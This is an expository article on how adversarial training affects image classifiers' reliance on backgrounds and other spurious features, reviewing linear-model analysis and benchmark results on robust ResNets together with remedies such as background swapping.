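Under the ℓ2 attack, using the spurious feature lowers the loss. The error without an attack nearly doubles, but the norm of the weights falls from 0.93 to 0.74, which lowers the loss by more than the extra error raises it. Intuitively, an ℓ2 attacker has to divide the budget between the two features. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both by the full 0.5, so a second feature offers no protection. Under that attack, shifting weight from the core to the spurious feature leaves the sum of the weights the same and makes the predictions worse.

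In the last row, the spurious feature is three times as large, so a third of the weight has the same effect on the prediction. The sum of the weights falls to 0.78, and using the spurious feature helps under the ℓ∞ attack too. In a photograph, the equivalent would be a background that differs so much between classes that a change within the budget hardly affects it.

If the two features become unrelated in new data, the error of the weights that give this protection, (0.7, 0.25), rises from 0.028 to 0.163 even without an attack, while the core-only weights still have an error of 0.015. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. Larger ℓ2 budgets moved more of the weight to the spurious features, but ℓ∞ training did so only when those features were scaled up.

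In the model, core and spurious features are separate parts of the input. This assumption is reasonable for an animal and its background, but less so for a misleading colour on the animal itself. The model also predicts a number, while an image classifier chooses a category.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied a two-category version and found that ℓ∞ perturbations can also reduce reliance on the spurious feature. When the spurious feature correlated strongly with the label and separated the categories better than the core feature did, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations lowered accuracy on balanced test data. When the correlation was moderate, or the core feature separated the categories better, ℓ∞ perturbations could raise that accuracy. These results come from a linear classifier and artificial data, because it is hard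 to measure how separable features are in real photographs.

### Tests on twenty robust ResNets

Moayeri and colleagues tested ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with five ℓ2 perturbation budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The networks come from the same public collection as the robust ResNets whose shape bias Geirhos, Gavrikov and their colleagues measured.

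Two of the tests add noise to one region of a picture at a time. If noise on the object lowers accuracy much more than noise on the background, the network depends mostly on the object. Relative foreground sensitivity measures this difference, adjusted for how well the network tolerates noise overall. The researchers calculated it on RIVAL10, which has ten broad categories, and a similar score on Salient ImageNet-1M, which marks the core regions of pictures from all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

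Two other tests replace the background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9 from nine broad categories, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another picture, either from the same category or from a random one. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between these two versions. Both versions have rough edges from the cutting and pasting, so the effect of these flaws should largely cancel out.

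The other is Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto photographs of land or water. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures. The gap is the difference in accuracy between matching and mismatched test pictures. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new last layer to tell the two types of bird apart.

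| Test | Sign of greater reliance on backgrounds | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL10 | Lower foreground sensitivity | Yes | Yes |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Lower core sensitivity | Yes | No |
| ImageNet-9 | Larger gap than the standard network | 9 of 10 networks | 5 of 10 networks |
| Waterbirds | Larger gap than the standard network | 10 of 10 networks | 6 of 10 networks |

On ImageNet-9, the ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the background came from a random category, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. The gaps on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds grew almost steadily with the budget.

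The weaker effect of ℓ∞ training agrees with the linear model. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that ℓ∞ training had no effect on Salient ImageNet-1M because backgrounds differ less among 1,000 narrow classes than among ten broad ones, so a smaller perturbation can make one class's background resemble another's. They did not measure the scale of the backgrounds, so this is a conjecture. Some larger ResNets had smaller gaps after ℓ∞ training than their standard versions. The linear model does not explain that, but the results of Wang, Pan and Wang suggest that it can happen.

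### Is the cause lower accuracy?

Robust networks are less accurate on ordinary photographs, and Xiao and colleagues found that less accurate standard networks tend to have larger background gaps. One of their standard networks, a small MobileNet with 67.9% ImageNet accuracy, correctly classified 69.7% of the pictures with same-category backgrounds and 56.1% of those with random ones. This relative loss of 19.5% is slightly larger than that of the most robust ResNet-50, even though the MobileNet was not adversarially trained. Architecture matters too, since an EfficientNet with almost the same ImageNet accuracy as their ResNet-50 had about twice its gap (11.9 points against 6.0).

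Comparing the two norms gives better evidence that lower accuracy is only part of the explanation. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks form pairs with similar ImageNet accuracy. For example, the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 reaches 62.8%, and the one trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 reaches 63.9%. If lower accuracy were the whole cause, both kinds of training should increase background reliance equally, but ℓ2 training consistently increased it more.

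A fifth test, using ObjectNet, is harder to interpret. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on ObjectNet by its ImageNet accuracy and found that the ratio was lower for robust networks. The same ratio stayed roughly constant for ImageNet-C, whose noise and blur affect object and background alike. They concluded that robust networks do worse specifically when spurious correlations no longer hold.

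However, the ObjectNet ratio would probably be lower for less accurate networks in any case. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that standard networks' ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracies fall close to a straight line when plotted on a logit scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Suppose that moving to ObjectNet always divides those odds by six. A network with 75% accuracy on ImageNet (odds of 3 to 1) would drop to 33%, or 44% of its original accuracy. One with 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) would drop to 20%, or 33% of its original accuracy. The less accurate network has a lower ratio even though both follow the same rule. A fairer test would compare robust networks' ObjectNet accuracy with what this line predicts from their ImageNet accuracy.

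ObjectNet also varies object rotation and camera viewpoint, and robust networks do poorly on rotated images anyway, so the drop may not be due to backgrounds.

### Editing the background of real photographs

In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested background reliance with more realistic pictures. They used an image generator to edit 4,352 ImageNet photographs, mostly of animals, while keeping the object itself. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three ResNet-50s lost after each change. Before the edits, the standard network classified 92.7% of the photographs correctly, the adversarially trained one 82.0%, and the one trained with stylized images 91.6%.

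| Change | Standard | Adversarially trained | Trained with stylized images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler background | 7.3 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| More complex background | 13.4 | 13.6 | 12.2 |
| Random background | 13.3 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Background edited adversarially | 29.9 | 37.9 | 33.2 |
| Object shrunk to 5% of the picture | 21.3 | 25.5 | 24.2 |
| Object rotated | 25.1 | 32.0 | 27.2 |

The results partly support Moayeri and colleagues. With a random background, the adversarially trained network lost 19% of its original accuracy, compared with 14% for the standard one, and Li, Chen and colleagues report that the losses grew with the ℓ2 budget. But the adversarially trained network did better than the standard one with simplified backgrounds and about equally well with more complex ones. It also lost more accuracy when the object was made smaller or rotated, so some of its loss with new backgrounds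 may reflect a general weakness on altered images.

Xiao and colleagues had already trained robust networks on the ImageNet-9 categories and found that this did not reduce the background gap. None of these studies suggests that adversarial training generally makes a network rely more on the object. There is fairly good evidence that ℓ2 training increases reliance on backgrounds, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The evidence for ℓ∞ training is mixed.

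### Spurious features that protect against attacks

If the linear model is right, a large spurious feature should make a network harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by adding a colour shift to CIFAR-10. In each picture, they raised every value in either the red or the green channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They paired red with five of the classes and green with the other five, then varied the share of pictures with the matching colour from 50% to 95%.

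They trained ResNet-18s normally on these pictures and attacked them on test pictures with the same correlation. The more reliable the colour was, the more accurate the network was under attack. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as without one. Changing the pictures' brightness instead of their colour gave a similar result.

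The shift of 0.25 helps because a common CIFAR-10 attack, which can change each pixel value by only 8/255 (about 0.03), is far too small to undo it. Even if the attack hides the details of a cat, the colour still rules out most of the classes with the other colour.

This feature is artificial, but backgrounds had a similar effect. Moayeri and colleagues trained robust networks further on ImageNet-9 pictures with either same-category or random backgrounds, then tested each network on the kind of pictures it had trained on. Same-category backgrounds improved accuracy on unattacked pictures, and in nearly all cases they improved accuracy under attack even more.

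Some spurious features are fragile, like the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied, but others are more robust than the object's own features. Adversarial vulnerability therefore cannot come from spurious features in general. A network that uses a robust spurious feature can score better under attack and still fail when the background changes.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, found related evidence in standard networks. For each ImageNet class, they searched for a small set of spatial frequencies, about 5% of the total, that was enough for a network to recognise the class. They regard such a set as a shortcut, and most of those they found correspond to textures. Under a one-step attack, networks were more accurate on classes with these shortcuts than on the others. They were also more accurate on these classes without an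 attack, so the shortcuts may not explain the difference. On paintings, cartoons and other renditions, where the usual textures are missing or different, the networks did worse on the shortcut classes.

### Preferring shape while relying on backgrounds

The same robust ResNets thus have a stronger shape bias and also rely more on backgrounds. These results are compatible because cue-conflict images contain no natural scenery, so a network can have a high shape bias on them however much it uses backgrounds in ordinary photographs.

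A single change can make a network favor shape over surface and also rely more on the background. Suppose a standard network gives an object's outline a weight of 1, its surface 2 and the background 1. When outline and surface conflict, the network follows the surface, by 2 to 1. Now suppose adversarial training lowers the surface's weight to 0.5, because much of its detail is fragile, and leaves the other two weights alone. The network now follows the outline, by 1 to 0.5, but the background's share of the total weight has risen from 25% to 40%.

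The network also becomes easier to mislead with a new background. When the background indicates the wrong category, the object's outline and surface now outweigh it by only 1.5 to 1, down from 3 to 1. The weights are invented, but the example shows that a network can rely more on backgrounds without learning anything new about them. It may just have lost some of the cues it used from the object. Accuracy on backgrounds alone would help to tell whether robust networks also extract more information from them, but Moayeri and colleagues did not report it.

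Other results fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues found that a robust AlexNet had fewer channels for dogs and more for sky than a standard one. Taori and colleagues found that some adversarially trained networks do better on renditions such as paintings, toys and sculptures than expected from their ordinary accuracy, in one case by 22.7 percentage points. One might expect this of a network that relies less on surface detail.

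Training with stylized images, another way to make networks rely on shape, does not solve the problem either. In tests by Li, Chen and colleagues, a network trained this way lost about as much accuracy on random backgrounds as the standard one. This fits the weak link Doshi and colleagues found between shape bias and classifying by the object. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey about language models, cites a finding that reducing one shortcut can increase dependence on others.

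People also use the scene to recognise objects, especially blurred or distorted ones, so relying on backgrounds does not by itself make a network unlike people. Xiao and colleagues think that networks depend on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise the object in most ImageNet pictures without the scene. However, neither they nor Moayeri and colleagues tested people on the altered pictures.

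The harm from using a background also depends on why the background correlates with the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the background will often remain useful in new photographs. If a photographer's signature happens to appear only on pictures of waterbirds, that correlation comes from how the data was collected, and the signature won't remain useful in new photographs.

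### Reducing reliance on backgrounds

The most direct remedy is to make backgrounds uninformative during training. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-9 pictures with random backgrounds. It was 71.5% accurate on test pictures with random backgrounds, compared with 53.6% for a network trained on the original pictures. On backgrounds alone, it was only 15% accurate, where guessing would give 11%. But on the original test pictures it was 73.2% accurate, compared with 86.0% for the other network, partly because it could no longer use helpful backgrounds.

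Li, Chen and colleagues avoided that loss with a milder version, swapping backgrounds at random during ordinary ImageNet training, using the 8,781 training pictures that had object outlines. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.0% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and from 83.7% to 85.0% on their edited pictures. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) develops this approach further.

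*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 reduced its reliance on backgrounds, with little loss of accuracy on the original ImageNet-9 pictures. The earlier layers must therefore already contain enough information about the object for a retrained last layer to give it more weight. This may be harder in a robust network if adversarial training has removed some of that information. In the Waterbirds test, Moayeri and colleagues trained a new last layer for each network, and the robust networks still had larger gaps. However, they trained those layers on pictures in which the background still predicted the bird.
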